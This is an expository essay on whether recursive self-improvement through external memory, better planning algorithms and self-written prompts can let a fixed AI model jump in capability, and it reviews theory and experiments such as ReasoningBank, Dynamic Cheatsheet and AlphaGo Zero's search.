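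Hanson's *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023) argues that it is quite rare for an advance to be very lumpy, to improve abilities broadly, or to be powerful and kept secret by one project for long. If each had an independent one-in-ten chance, all three would coincide once in a thousand cases. One reader objected that self-improvement would make an advance both broad and lumpy. If those two always came together, the chance would be one in a hundred.

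### Is human culture a good precedent?

The case for a jump relies heavily on the rise of human culture. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that this precedent has no bearing on AI. His reasoning goes as follows:

1. An animal learns throughout its life, but what it has learned dies with it. Only its genes reach the next generation.
2. Learning within a lifetime is much faster than evolution. A brain that makes two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one.
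3. Culture let humans pass on some of what they had learned. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes.
4. Human progress jumped because culture closed this gap. Individual brains had been improving smoothly all along.
5. AI developers have no comparable gap to close. They put most of their computation into training one large model, and that model already learns from knowledge that people have accumulated.

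Developers waste some computation by training each new model from scratch. Pope argues that reusing earlier training would add little, because each leading model uses several times more computation than the last. If each used ten times as much as its predecessor, for example, perfect reuse of all earlier training would add only about 11% to the newest model's computation.

Pope still thinks a fast takeoff is possible in two ways. AI could contribute to AI research, with progress speeding up sharply once it contributes more than people do, or it could seek out new training data that gives it useful abilities. He expects either kind of takeoff to be less abrupt than the human one. He also doubts that an AI could get far in a new field without gathering data from it, just as scientific theory stalls without experiments.

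The best answer to Pope, at least for the three routes, is that his argument concerns training. A fixed model is more like one of his animals, because it loses what it has learned when the task ends. External memory lets it keep what it learned. Pope could fairly reply that this is a much smaller gain than culture gave humans, because a model starts each task with a vast stock of human knowledge and developers can train its successor on records of its work.

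A reader of Pope's essay suggested that AI could cross a threshold of understanding beyond which everything already on the internet becomes much more useful to it. The reader expected that copies of their 12-year-old self, given 1,000 years with the whole internet, would produce little of value. Copies of their 19-year-old self might do no better, but they had some chance of being extremely useful because they could choose what to study and divide the work sensibly. Another reader doubted that crossing such a threshold would cause a jump, since developers who already use AI to filter training data would get the benefit earlier.

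Yudkowsky would also dispute how much of the jump in human ability came from culture. He argues that natural selection added fairly few genes between the apes and us, and that the result could do physics and engineering that no ancestor had practised. Pope attributes that range of abilities to the growing stock of knowledge. Both could be right, because culture only helps a brain that can use it.

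Pope has shown that the jump in human capabilities is not by itself a reason to expect one in AI. How much a working agent loses by forgetting is a separate question that requires experiments with memory.

### What a fixed model cannot add

Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, doubts that AI self-improvement can go far. In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself* (2026), he calls it "nonsense" that an AI will start generating better and better AIs by itself. To do so, he says, it would also have to improve its training and hardware and test the results exhaustively in the real world. He adds that programs have been refining their own performance through feedback for decades.

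An agent with fixed weights cannot improve its model's training. If lasting progress depends on that, notes, prompts and search can only draw out what is already there. Information theory offers a precise version of this idea, the data processing inequality:

I(W; N) ≤ I(W; θ, D)

However long an AI system thinks, the notes and prompts it writes can't contain more information about the world than its weights and inputs together already do. Those inputs are everything the system has received from outside, including its original scaffold.

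But an agent that acts keeps receiving new inputs, so D grows. The real-world tests Bentley demands would add to D, but they can be slow. An agent that rewrites its prompt in five minutes but needs a month to find out whether the new one works can complete only twelve rounds of revision a year.

The inequality also doesn't account for computation. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, but knowing them doesn't make anyone a good player. A long enough search can produce strong play from the rules alone. So the ceiling view requires a narrower definition of what the weights "contain".

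One option is to count an ability as present if the model succeeds at least occasionally. If it succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a hundred independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. Search can make a rare success reliable, provided that something recognises it, but it can't help when the chance of success on each attempt is zero.

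Even with this ceiling on single steps, a scaffold can let a model finish whole projects that it would otherwise almost always fail. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the model gets each right half the time. It completes the whole task about once in a million attempts, which any ordinary test would record as zero. With a scaffold that checks each step and repeats the failures, the model needs only about 40 step attempts on average to finish.

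J. S. Hall argues more generally that even if people can build an AI equal to themselves, and that AI can build another equal, it does not follow that either could improve itself without limit.

### The "self" in self-improvement

Anthropic reports that by May 2026 its model Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged. Salvaggio (2026) cites this figure in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* and asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. If Claude's code helps to train a new model, the improvement is in that successor, not in Claude itself. An agent that rewrites its own scaffold may improve as a whole, but the same model, with unchanged weights, writes every revision and often evaluates it too.

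Salvaggio compares a closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker, so that each pass distorts the sound further. He doesn't think running many agents solves this, because the loop needs variety and copies of one model share the same training. He does not call the problem impossible, but he thinks something has to supply a signal and something has to be able to change it. He quotes Chen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*: "every improvement loop is a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment."

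In Minecraft that signal was easy to get, because it was clear whether the dragon had died. The Pokémon agent that trusted its own faulty tool got stuck because it lacked a good signal. Salvaggio's objection is strongest in the fields that worried Byrnes, where there is no automatic checker and a bad note can look sensible for months.

In Eric Drexler's proposal for advanced AI, no single system improves itself. Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services* describes the proposal as many narrow services, often from different firms, in which learning how to do a task is a separate service from doing it. Improvement happens across an industry, as it does with ordinary software. Rohin Shah, a critic of the proposal, expects that once someone can build a single agent to do these tasks, it will outperform such a collection at most of them. He also points out that an agent can keep learning after training if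 it has external memory and can run its own planning process. Such an agent would be a single system improving itself.

### What each view predicts

A steady rise in ability would fit both views for a while. But if someone kept improving the scaffold around one old model, gradualists would expect further gains, while people who believe in a ceiling would expect the gains to level off until someone trained a new model.

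| Route | If the gains are gradual | If the weights set a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| External memory | Crude notes already help, and each better version adds a modest amount. No particular quantity of notes sets off a sharp rise. | Notes supply local facts and prevent repeated mistakes. Gains then flatten, and more notes do not give the model skills it lacked. |
| Better planning algorithm | Many small improvements add up, often as computation gets cheaper. Rivals soon copy them. | More search helps until the model can no longer propose or recognise a better plan. An exact simulator or checker raises that limit. |
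| Self-written prompts | Successive revisions bring small gains, and developers collect many of them before any agent does. | The best prompt makes occasional successes reliable, perhaps suddenly. Further rewriting then adds little, and weak models gain least. |

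## Does external memory let a fixed model do more, and keep improving?

External memory could let a fixed model finish work that is too large for its context window, and there is good evidence that it does. It could also let an agent keep improving as its notes accumulate. A sudden jump in capability would need this second effect, but the best round-by-round record so far shows a quick early gain and then a plateau.

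### What a notebook adds in theory

A language model that always picks its most likely next token is deterministic, so the same text in its window always produces the same output. If the vocabulary contains V tokens and the window holds L of them, the model can be in only about Vᴸ different states, which makes it a finite automaton (a machine with a fixed number of states). For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 4,096, that is about 10²⁰⁴⁸⁰ states, too many to run out of in practice. But the model can still get stuck in a loop. If the window returns to exactly the text it held earlier, and nothing new arrives from outside, the model will keep repeating everything it has done since then. A note stored outside the window that records the failed attempt can break the loop.

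Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, proved that a store the model can read and write removes the limit altogether. The model was Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, with its weights unchanged. The store was a dictionary in which each name points to a value, and the system ran in a cycle:

1. A simple program fetches the current instruction, which is a prompt, from the dictionary.
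2. The program fills in any stored values that the prompt refers to.
3. The model reads the prompt and writes out what to store and which instruction comes next.
4. The program copies this into the dictionary and starts again, unless the next instruction is "halt".

The model acts as the processor of a computer and the dictionary as its memory. Schuurmans kept the surrounding program so simple that it could not supply the computing power itself. He prompted the model to imitate a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program if it has enough storage. This machine has only 15 states and two symbols, so there were just 29 cases, and Schuurmans checked the model's answer in each. If the model always gets all 29 right, a computation of any length will be right too.

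The proof is sound, but it shows only that memory gives a fixed model room for any computation. Someone still has to come up with the program. The machine's whole rule table fits on an index card, and a person with that card and endless paper could also run any program. Schuurmans wrote the prompts, and the model only had to follow them. Some other models failed even at that, and Schuurmans could not get this one to reliably handle instructions of the form "if this, do that, otherwise do something else".

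Writing out intermediate steps has a similar effect. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of steps in a row before it has to write something down. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) works out how much the writing adds. Its results rest on standard conjectures about which problems are harder than others. In these results, n is the length of the input.

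Without written steps, even a transformer with ideal weights cannot solve some problems that sound easy, such as finding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets. Allowing a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of the input length, n, adds little. With a number of steps proportional to n, a transformer can imitate any finite automaton, and with a number proportional to n², it can solve the street problem. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of n, transformers can solve exactly the problems in the class P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows as some fixed power of n. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a related result by other researchers, in which written steps let a network with a fixed number of layers solve problems that would otherwise need more and more layers.

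Merrill and Sabharwal's proof depends on this relation:

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n))

The left side is the set of problems that a Turing machine can solve in t(n) steps. The right side is the set that some transformer can solve with t(n) written steps. Each written step can therefore do the work of at least one step of a Turing machine, which is a very basic computer. This is inefficient, because each written step requires running a large network once. Merrill and Sabharwal expect long computations of this kind to be impractical.

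The weights in their theorems are also chosen to suit the proof, so the theorems do not describe any particular trained model. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) shows that a language model with no external memory can simulate a universal Turing machine, as long as its written reasoning can continue without limit. In theory, then, a long enough chain of thought can replace external memory, but real agents still need external memory because their context windows fill up.

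### How reliability can look like a jump

All these proofs assume that the model gets every step right. Suppose an agent adds two 10,000-digit numbers the way children learn to at school. A file holds its current position and the digit to carry. At each step the model reads the file and the next two digits, writes one digit of the answer, and updates the file. One slip spoils the sum. If each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a faultless run is:

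p¹⁰⁰⁰⁰

| Accuracy per step | Chance of a faultless 10,000-digit sum | Length at which half of all sums are faultless |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.00005 | about 690 digits |
| 0.9999 | 0.37 | about 6,900 digits |
| 0.99999 | 0.90 | about 69,000 digits |

The same smooth progress can look sudden or gradual depending on what is measured. Tests using only 10,000-digit sums would show total failure, then partial success, then near mastery, while the longest sum the agent could usually manage would grow tenfold each time the error rate fell tenfold. If the error rate halved every year, success on 10,000-digit sums would climb from 5% to 50% in just over two years, which would feel abrupt to anyone waiting for it.

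A better scaffold could also produce a real jump in capability here. Suppose the agent computes each digit twice and redoes it if the two results differ. If each step is 0.999 accurate and errors are independent, both results are wrong for at most one digit in a million, and the chance of a faultless sum rises from 0.00005 to about 0.99 for roughly twice the computation. But a model often makes the same mistake twice, and a fully deterministic model given the same prompt always repeats its mistakes.

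Writing a three-line program that adds the numbers exactly would take much less work, so the best thing for an agent to save in its notebook may be a tool like this program.

### What agents write down, and when

Language model agents with external memory became common in 2023. In Reflexion, an agent wrote down why an attempt had failed and read this before its next try. It kept these reflections only for retries of the same task, as Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recursa*. Voyager, which played Minecraft, saved programs it had written so that it could reuse them as skills. MemGPT moved text between the context window and an outside store, much as an operating system moves data between fast memory and disk. Since then, hyperagents, which are agents that rewrite their own methods of improvement, have invented memory stores for themselves.

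*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a good example of a current design. When the agent finishes a task, the model that runs it reads a record of the attempt and judges whether it succeeded, without seeing the right answer. The model then writes up to three lessons about why the approach worked or, if it failed, how to avoid the mistake. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of advice, and must not mention particular websites.

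When a new task arrives, the system converts its wording into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, to find the most similar earlier task. The lessons from that one task are added to the agent's instructions, and the agent must discuss whether each is relevant before it acts. The system never deletes or merges stored lessons. Ouyang and colleagues deliberately kept storage and retrieval simple so that any gain would come from the lessons themselves.

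Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, use a single document that the model keeps rewriting. In one version, the model answers a question and then revises the sheet. In the other, it first looks up the three most similar earlier questions along with its own answers, revises the sheet with the new question in mind, and only then answers. Pruning is part of the rewriting, because the model can drop entries that look wrong or that a better method has replaced. Nobody tells it which of its answers were correct. (ACE, short for "agentic context engineering", applies a similar idea to an agent's instructions.)

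### How much the notes help

Ouyang and colleagues tested their agent on WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of shopping sites, forums and similar websites. The agent started with an empty memory and was given 684 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 48.8% of them with the lessons and 40.5% without. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 46.7% to 53.9% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 41.7% to 46.3%. All three models also needed fewer steps. On SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the two Gemini models gained 4.6 and 3.4 percentage points.

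These gains are useful but far too small to count as a jump. On the shopping tasks, giving Gemini 2.5 Flash five attempts and letting it choose the best raised its success rate by 3.2 points without memory and by 5.4 points with memory. In the runs with memory, the agent also compared the five attempts to write better lessons. Memory thus made the extra computation more productive. An improvement loop would require this, so the result is a hint that memory could do more, but the effect here is small.

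Suzgun and colleagues report what does look like a jump in the Game of 24, where a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. Given 7, 7, 8 and 11, for example, one answer is 8 × (7 + 7 − 11). GPT-4o solved 10% of 100 puzzles with a plain prompt, and 19% with an empty cheatsheet and detailed instructions that included advice on writing and running code. When it could keep notes, it solved 99%. Early in the series it wrote a short program that tried every combination, and it stored this program and reused it from then on. A computer can try them all almost instantly, because there are at most 7,680 (24 orders of the numbers, 64 choices of operations and five ways to place the brackets).

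This was an overhang, because GPT-4o could already write the program but did so only occasionally until one note led it to do so regularly. After that, further notes could add almost nothing. As with the first Ender Dragon, the improvement would barely show on a broader measure of ability.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet went through the same procedure and improved only from 12% to 14%, because it kept doing the arithmetic by hand. But on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition paper with 30 questions, its notes helped it improve from 23% to 50%. Whether memory helps a model use an ability it wasn't using therefore depends partly on whether it writes down the right thing, which is hard to predict from the model's general strength. This gives some support to people who expect surprises, although these surprises were confined to particular kinds of problem.

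Memory can also hold the task itself. Recursive Language Models keep a long text outside the context window, and the model splits it up and calls itself on the pieces. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer, Paul and colleagues, 2026) replaces these calls with complete agents, each with its own context window, files and tools. A parent agent writes a program to start them all at once, then collects their answers from a shared file.

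The recursive agents were tested on Oolong-Synthetic, whose questions require a model to combine facts scattered across a text of up to 4 million tokens. Every system in the comparison ran on GPT-5. GPT-5 scored 59.22% when given the whole text, Recursive Language Models scored 64.38%, and Codex, a coding agent that could search files, scored 71.75%. The recursive agents scored 81.36%, 22 points higher than the same model given the whole text.

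The last ten points of that gap deserve some caution, since Lumer and colleagues took the three lower scores from another paper and did not measure the cost of running their own system. With one agent per entry, a text with 1,772 entries would need 1,772 agents. The advantage is also least certain on very long texts, where memory should matter most. At 262,000 tokens and at 1, 2 and 4 million, the recursive agents scored between 53% and 67%, below Codex's average across all lengths, though each score comes from only about 15 questions.

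The same idea can also make a model much less accurate. *DAR* (2026) tested a version of Recursive Language Models on problems that require applying written rules. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 0.863 to 0.125 on the Airline problems and from 0.692 to 0.114 on SARA-Numeric. It hardly changed on SARA-Binary, where the answer is one of two options. The setup capped the number of rounds and calls, so a version with higher limits might do better. Still, dividing up a text works best when each piece makes sense on its own, which is often not the case with rules.

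### Notes for AI research

An improvement loop would need notes that help with AI research itself. *Towards Smarter and Safer Self-Improving AI* (Jaiswal, 2026), a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, tested whether notes can do this for a GPT-5.4 coding agent on six machine-learning tasks. In each task, the agent tried to improve a small training program that could run for at most ten minutes.

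The memory had three levels: notes on a single task, notes on a family of similar tasks, and general notes on how to do research. The agent working on a task read all three but wrote only to the first. After each round, the model looked for patterns and updated the other two in separate calls. The agent ran four experiments per task in each of ten rounds, and a comparison agent without lasting notes had the same 40 attempts per task.

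Memory improved the result on five of the six tasks, though one of those was practically a tie, and the result on the sixth got slightly worse. The average relative gain was 1.00%. Accuracy at recognising cassava leaf diseases rose most, from 83.1% to 84.9%. The agent with memory also had extra calls to reflect on its results, which might account for part of the difference. Jaiswal calls the findings preliminary.

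The agent carried lessons from one task to another, as its notebooks show. While working on cassava leaves, it found that the program was spending much of its time waiting for images to load, and it made a note to check for this before changing the model. It did so on a later task, telling cats from dogs. The program then got through about 145 passes over the data in ten minutes instead of 86, and its error measure fell by 9.3%. But the final score on that task was only 1.4% better than the comparison agent's, so the agent without notes apparently found improvements of similar value within 40 attempts. Memory may help more when experiments take weeks and an agent can run only a few.

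### When notes make an agent worse

A wrong note can do more damage than a wrong answer, because the agent may reuse the note. ReasoningBank's lessons depend on the model's judgment of whether each attempt succeeded, and on the shopping tasks Gemini 2.5 Flash judged correctly only 72.7% of the time. If it was as likely to mistake a failure for a success as a success for a failure, about 28% of the attempts it counted as successes would have been failures.

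The judge's accuracy mattered surprisingly little. Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges of different quality and found similar success rates for any accuracy between 70% and 90%, with the best result at 100%. General advice such as "check the filters before you answer" may still be useful when it comes from a failed attempt. Copying a routine from a failed attempt is riskier. An older method that stores whole workflows dropped from 44.4% to 42.2% on the shopping tasks when its memory also included failed attempts.

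Weak models benefit less from external memory. Suzgun and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini gained little from its cheatsheet because it solved too few problems. The cheatsheet filled up with flawed strategies, which the model was poor at correcting.

Some notes hold for the task the agent was working on but not for others. In Jaiswal's experiment, averaging a model's weights during training greatly improved the cat-and-dog classifier, and the agent noted this as a promising rule for image tasks. Relying on the averaged weights then failed badly on a plant disease task, and heavy averaging hurt the cassava task. The agent narrowed the rule only because it had tested the rule again.

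Faulty measurements are more dangerous. In a related experiment, a simulated robot learning to pick up a nut reached a 93.8% success rate during training, yet it never kept hold of the nut in the test videos. An agent that recorded only the peak success rate would have saved a failure as a success. Jaiswal warns that such a false conclusion can become a reusable lesson and affect many later tasks. A shared memory store can spread harmful behaviour in the same way.

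A correct note is also useless if the agent never retrieves it, and a search for similar wording can miss it. In one task that Zhu and colleagues used, the agent had to find a law firm's latest signed merger with a "no-shop" clause, which stops the seller from seeking other buyers. Without learned notes, the agent searched for that phrase first. It later found clauses headed "Exclusivity" and "No Solicitation", but did not accept them as equivalent and named the wrong deal. With notes, it searched for all three terms from the start and found the right deal.

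Looking only at similar tasks has the same weakness. In Jaiswal's thesis, a lesson from work on a language model, about the order in which to try changes, carried over to an image classifier. ReasoningBank's method, which takes lessons from the single most similar task, might well have missed it. Giving the agent every note avoids the problem only while the notes fit in the context window.

Ren and colleagues describe changes to a scaffold as typically faster and easier to reverse than changes to weights. An agent can quickly delete a bad line from its notes if it recognises that the line is bad.

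### Does ability keep rising with experience?

Most of these experiments report one average for a whole run, which doesn't show whether the thousandth note helps more or less than the tenth. People disagree about this. Zhu and colleagues report something closer to a curve. Their agents worked for a fictional law firm with 9,288 files, and an answer counted as correct only if it met every criterion on a checklist.

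The agents first mapped the files and practised on questions they made up. They then learned from 150 tasks. Several learners each took a topic, tried its tasks, diagnosed the failures and edited the notes. They kept an edit only if it fixed something without breaking anything. The system merged their notes and ran four more rounds on all 150 tasks. The same model did the tasks and the learning, and its weights stayed fixed. The table gives the percentage of 100 held-out tasks that the model answered correctly.

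| Stage | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No learned notes | 30 | 35 |
| After mapping and practice | 33 | 34 |
| Round 1 | 48 | 46 |
| Round 2 | 55 | 43 |
| Round 3 | 43 | 46 |
| Round 4 | 52 | 39 |
| Round 5 | 48 | 40 |

Zhu and colleagues' main result for DeepSeek is a rise from 30% to 55%, where 55% is the best of five rounds on the test tasks themselves. The average of the five is 49%. With 100 tasks, chance alone can easily move a score by five points, so the changes after round 1 may mean very little. Both models gained a lot at first and then stopped improving, and Qwen may even have got worse.

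The learning system was supposed to improve too, since the learners kept notes on how earlier learning had gone. Later rounds did not bring larger gains, as they should have if the notes had made the learners much better at learning. This comparison is imperfect because only the first round divided the tasks by topic. How the work was organised clearly mattered, since a single learner working on all 150 tasks never got DeepSeek above 43%.

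The plateau fits the view that the weights limit how well the agents can do, but all five rounds used the same 150 tasks, so the agents may instead have learned all they could from those tasks. The sharp rise in round 1 doesn't show that there was a critical point, because that round contained many cycles of trying and editing, and the scores don't show how the gain built up within it.

Other experiments give better evidence of a ceiling. In Zhou (2026), *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, a fixed DeepSeek model rewrote its own scaffold, including its memory, to play text-based games. Its progress scores rose by 15 to 39 percentage points on four sets of moderately difficult games but did not rise on NetHack, a much harder game. According to Zhou, this was because the model lacked the basic ability and got too little useful feedback from the game. These two causes are hard to separate, since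 a player who always dies early sees few signs of what works.

In *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026), a model trained to hand parts of a task to copies of itself solved 88% of the hard tasks. A model trained to work alone solved 48%, even when it had 25 tries at each task and needed only one success. A model with a 5% chance of solving a task would succeed at least once in 25 independent tries about 72% of the time, so the model working alone probably had very little chance on many of the tasks it failed. A scaffold that passed summaries from one worker to the next did not close the gap either. At least on these tasks, using helpers well was partly a skill that had to be trained into the weights.

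### An experiment that could settle the question

A simple model shows what a critical point would require. Suppose an agent has N useful notes and gains a new ones per round from its tasks alone. Each existing note also helps it find b further notes per round, while a fraction c of the notes goes out of date or gets lost among the others:

Nₜ₊₁ = Nₜ + a + (b − c)Nₜ

If b is smaller than c, the number of useful notes levels off at a ÷ (c − b). With a at 10, b at 0.03 and c at 0.05, that is 500 notes. Raising b to 0.049 raises the level to 10,000, and once b passes 0.05 there is no limit. So a small improvement in how well notes lead to other notes could greatly enlarge the store. The model's ability would jump only if it could also use all those notes, and the NetHack result suggests that it sometimes can't.

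Researchers could measure this by giving one fixed model a long stream of new tasks, say 100,000. After 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tasks, they would freeze its notes and test it on held-out tasks. A second agent would get the same amount of computation but no lasting notes. Each test would need 2,500 tasks to bring the margin of error down to about one percentage point. Several runs with the tasks in different orders would show whether any sharp rise in performance came at the same stage each time.

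The researchers would also need to test whether agents write better notes as they gain experience. They could have an agent that has done 100 tasks and one that has done 10,000 write notes on the same new set of tasks, then give each set of notes to a fresh copy of the model. If the copy with the more experienced agent's notes did no better, an improvement loop could not work, because it depends on notes getting better with experience.

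If gains shrink to nothing while the task stream still offers new things to learn, that would be evidence for a ceiling. A roughly constant gain for every tenfold increase in experience would be evidence for gradual progress. Evidence for a critical point would require the gain per task to start growing at some stage, in repeated runs and on many kinds of tasks. The existing experiments are far too short to rule out such growth. ReasoningBank's WebArena test covered 684 tasks, and the law firm's agents learned from 150.

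## How much a better planning algorithm adds

Notes mostly help an agent in situations that resemble ones it has met before. A planning algorithm can also help in new situations, because it works out the consequences of each option. Board games give the clearest measure of how much planning adds, since their rules are exact and every game has a result.

### How search strengthens a fixed network

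Suppose a neural network estimates a program's chance of winning from any position in a game. It gives 60% for the position after move A and 50% for the position after move B, so a program that relies on these estimates alone plays A. If the program instead looks one reply ahead, the network gives it a 20% chance after the opponent's best reply to A and 45% after the best reply to B, so it plays B. The network hasn't changed, but the program now applies it to positions nearer the end of the game, which are usually easier to judge.

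AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that learned without human games, does this on a large scale:

1. **Propose:** the network gives each legal move a probability, P.
2. **Look ahead:** the program follows a line of play, at each position taking the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average score found so far after that move. U is a bonus proportional to P ÷ (1 + N), where N is the number of times the program has already tried the move, so promising but neglected moves get a turn.
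3. **Score:** when the line reaches a new position, the network estimates who will win from there.
4. **Back up:** the program averages this estimate into Q for every move on the line.
5. **Choose:** after many such passes, it favours the move it has tried most often.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports the strength of AlphaGo Zero with and without search. The network alone, playing its most probable move, had an Elo rating of 3,055. With five seconds of search per move, the rating was 5,185. A 200-point gap means the stronger player wins about 75% of games. If the scale holds over a gap of 2,130 points, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search.

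The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in October 2015 was rated 3,144. Ratings rose by about 1,000 points a year from then until AlphaGo Zero appeared two years later, so search added about as much as two years of that unusually fast progress. But every version of AlphaGo had already used tree search, so search did not cause a two-year jump. Much of the network's own strength also came from search, which had produced the games it learned from.

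### Training the network to imitate the search

*Policy Gradient Search* (2019) points out that search finds strong moves for one position but learns nothing that carries over to other positions. A neural network does carry knowledge over, so the two work well together. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) calls the combination expert iteration. The search (the expert) finds better moves than the network (the apprentice) would choose. Training then adjusts the network to choose those moves without searching, so the next search starts from a better network and finds even better moves.

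AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, using 1,600 passes of search to choose each move. Its neural network was trained to predict the moves the search selected and the winner of each game. After 36 hours the program was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues report that it improved smoothly throughout training.

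The search algorithm stayed the same throughout, and all the learning went into the weights. A model with fixed weights therefore gets only the first half of the loop, the search. Adding search makes it stronger once, by an amount that depends on the network and the time available, but it starts the next problem with the same network. It can save the results of a search in notes, as GPT-4o did with its program for the Game of 24, but a note usually covers far fewer situations than a trained network does.

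### Trading training for search

If search and training can both raise performance, more of one should make up for less of the other. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured this trade-off in Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 networks on boards of different sizes, and let some of those trained on the largest board search through trees of between 1 and 512 positions. Each tenfold increase in training computation reduced the search needed to play equally well to about one fifteenth.

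Performance rose smoothly with training on every board size. Jones had wondered whether it would spike suddenly, which might mean that a network had learned some key insight, but warns that the smooth rise could be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes similarly regular gains from training in Connect Four and Pentago.

For language models, using more computation at test time is usually compared with doing more reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts. Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025) estimates the gains from each using charts that OpenAI published for its reasoning models. With 100 times more computation at test time, accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from about 20% to 80%. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times more computation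 for the same gain. He concludes that most future gains from this kind of training would require models to think for longer, which costs money at every use.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that these estimates rest on a few data points and that better training methods can change the rate. It also reports that reinforcement learning lets models do tasks that no amount of test-time computation had made possible before. This matters for a fixed model because the exchange rate between training and test-time computation applies only to tasks that both can make possible. Newer models also need fewer tokens for the same result, according to Epoch AI. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on a hard mathematics benchmark, and by December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million.

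Developers who expect to use a lot of search can also plan for it in training. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, point out that 70 attempts by a model with a billion weights take about as much computation as one attempt by a model with 70 billion. When they counted the computation for repeated attempts, the best choice was a much smaller model trained on far more text than usual. They tested only models with under a billion weights, but their result suggests that search adds more to a model trained with search in mind.

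### Why more search brings less and less

Repeated attempts are the simplest form of search, and the mix of easy and hard problems makes their returns fall off. Suppose a model solves 40% of the problems in a test half the time, another 30% one time in 20, and another 20% one time in a thousand. It never solves the remaining 10%. If attempts are independent and a perfect checker picks out any correct answer, the results are:

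| Attempts per problem | Problems solved | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | |
| 10 | 52% | 31 points |
| 100 | 72% | 20 points |
| 1,000 | 83% | 11 points |
| 10,000 | 90% | 7 points |

The first nine extra attempts add 31 percentage points, and the last 9,000 add seven. No number of attempts gets past 90%.

Real models behave similarly when they think for longer. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) examined 19 models and found that accuracy rose steadily each time computation multiplied, then leveled off. It leveled off early on school mathematics and much later on competition problems.

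Thinking for too long can even lower accuracy. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) gave two 32-billion-weight models between 500 and 16,000 tokens for each competition problem. Each extra 500 tokens helped less as the total grew, and beyond 12,000 tokens they lowered accuracy. A better strategy can avoid some of this loss. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared strategies on eight models. No strategy was best in every case, but results from the best available one kept improving as the compute budget grew.

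### How reasoning models took over some of the search

Tree of Thoughts (2023) added search to a language model using a scaffold of ordinary code. Like AlphaGo Zero's network, the model both proposed and scored options: it wrote several possible next steps towards a solution and rated how promising each was. The scaffold kept track of the branches, expanded the promising ones and dropped the rest.

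Reasoning models now do much of this in a single chain of thought. Reinforcement learning rewards chains that end in a correct answer, so it favours useful habits such as breaking a problem into parts, noticing a mistake and changing approach. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that on some benchmarks a model without this training would need ten times more training computation to match one that has it. Ord finds that most of the benefit comes from length. In one pair of Claude models, the reasoning model was slightly better when both used the same number of tokens, but it could make good use of a chain about 30 times longer, which helped much more.

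So developers have already trained models to do some of what a search scaffold once did, which leaves less untapped capability for the next scaffold to release. External search still has one clear advantage when a model starts with a misconception. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* that a single chain keeps no alternative branches, so the model has to notice its mistake and correct it. A search that keeps several branches can continue with another.

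### Better planners, with and without new weights

Classical planning problems are good for comparing algorithms because their rules are explicit and software can check every plan. In Blocksworld, for instance, the planner must restack blocks one at a time into a given arrangement. Finding a valid plan is easy, but no known method finds the shortest plan quickly in every case.

In *Self-Improvement for Fast, High-Quality Plan Generation*, Gieselmann, von Huelsen and colleagues at Amazon (2026) applied a form of expert iteration to such problems. They first trained a small network on plans from a fast but wasteful planner. In each round, the network wrote 200 plans for each of 2,000 problems. The system merged the valid plans for each problem into a map of positions and moves, found the shortest route through it, and trained the network on that route. The route might begin like one plan and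 end like another, so it could be shorter than any plan the network had written.

Over 15 rounds, the average Blocksworld plan shrank from 69.7 steps to 41.8. The first three rounds removed 20.5 steps and the last three only 0.4. Gains shrank partly because the plans had few unnecessary steps left. The trained network could find the shortest plan for 600 of the 625 problems where it was known. But gains also shrank on delivery problems, where the network had found the shortest plan for only 95 of 169.

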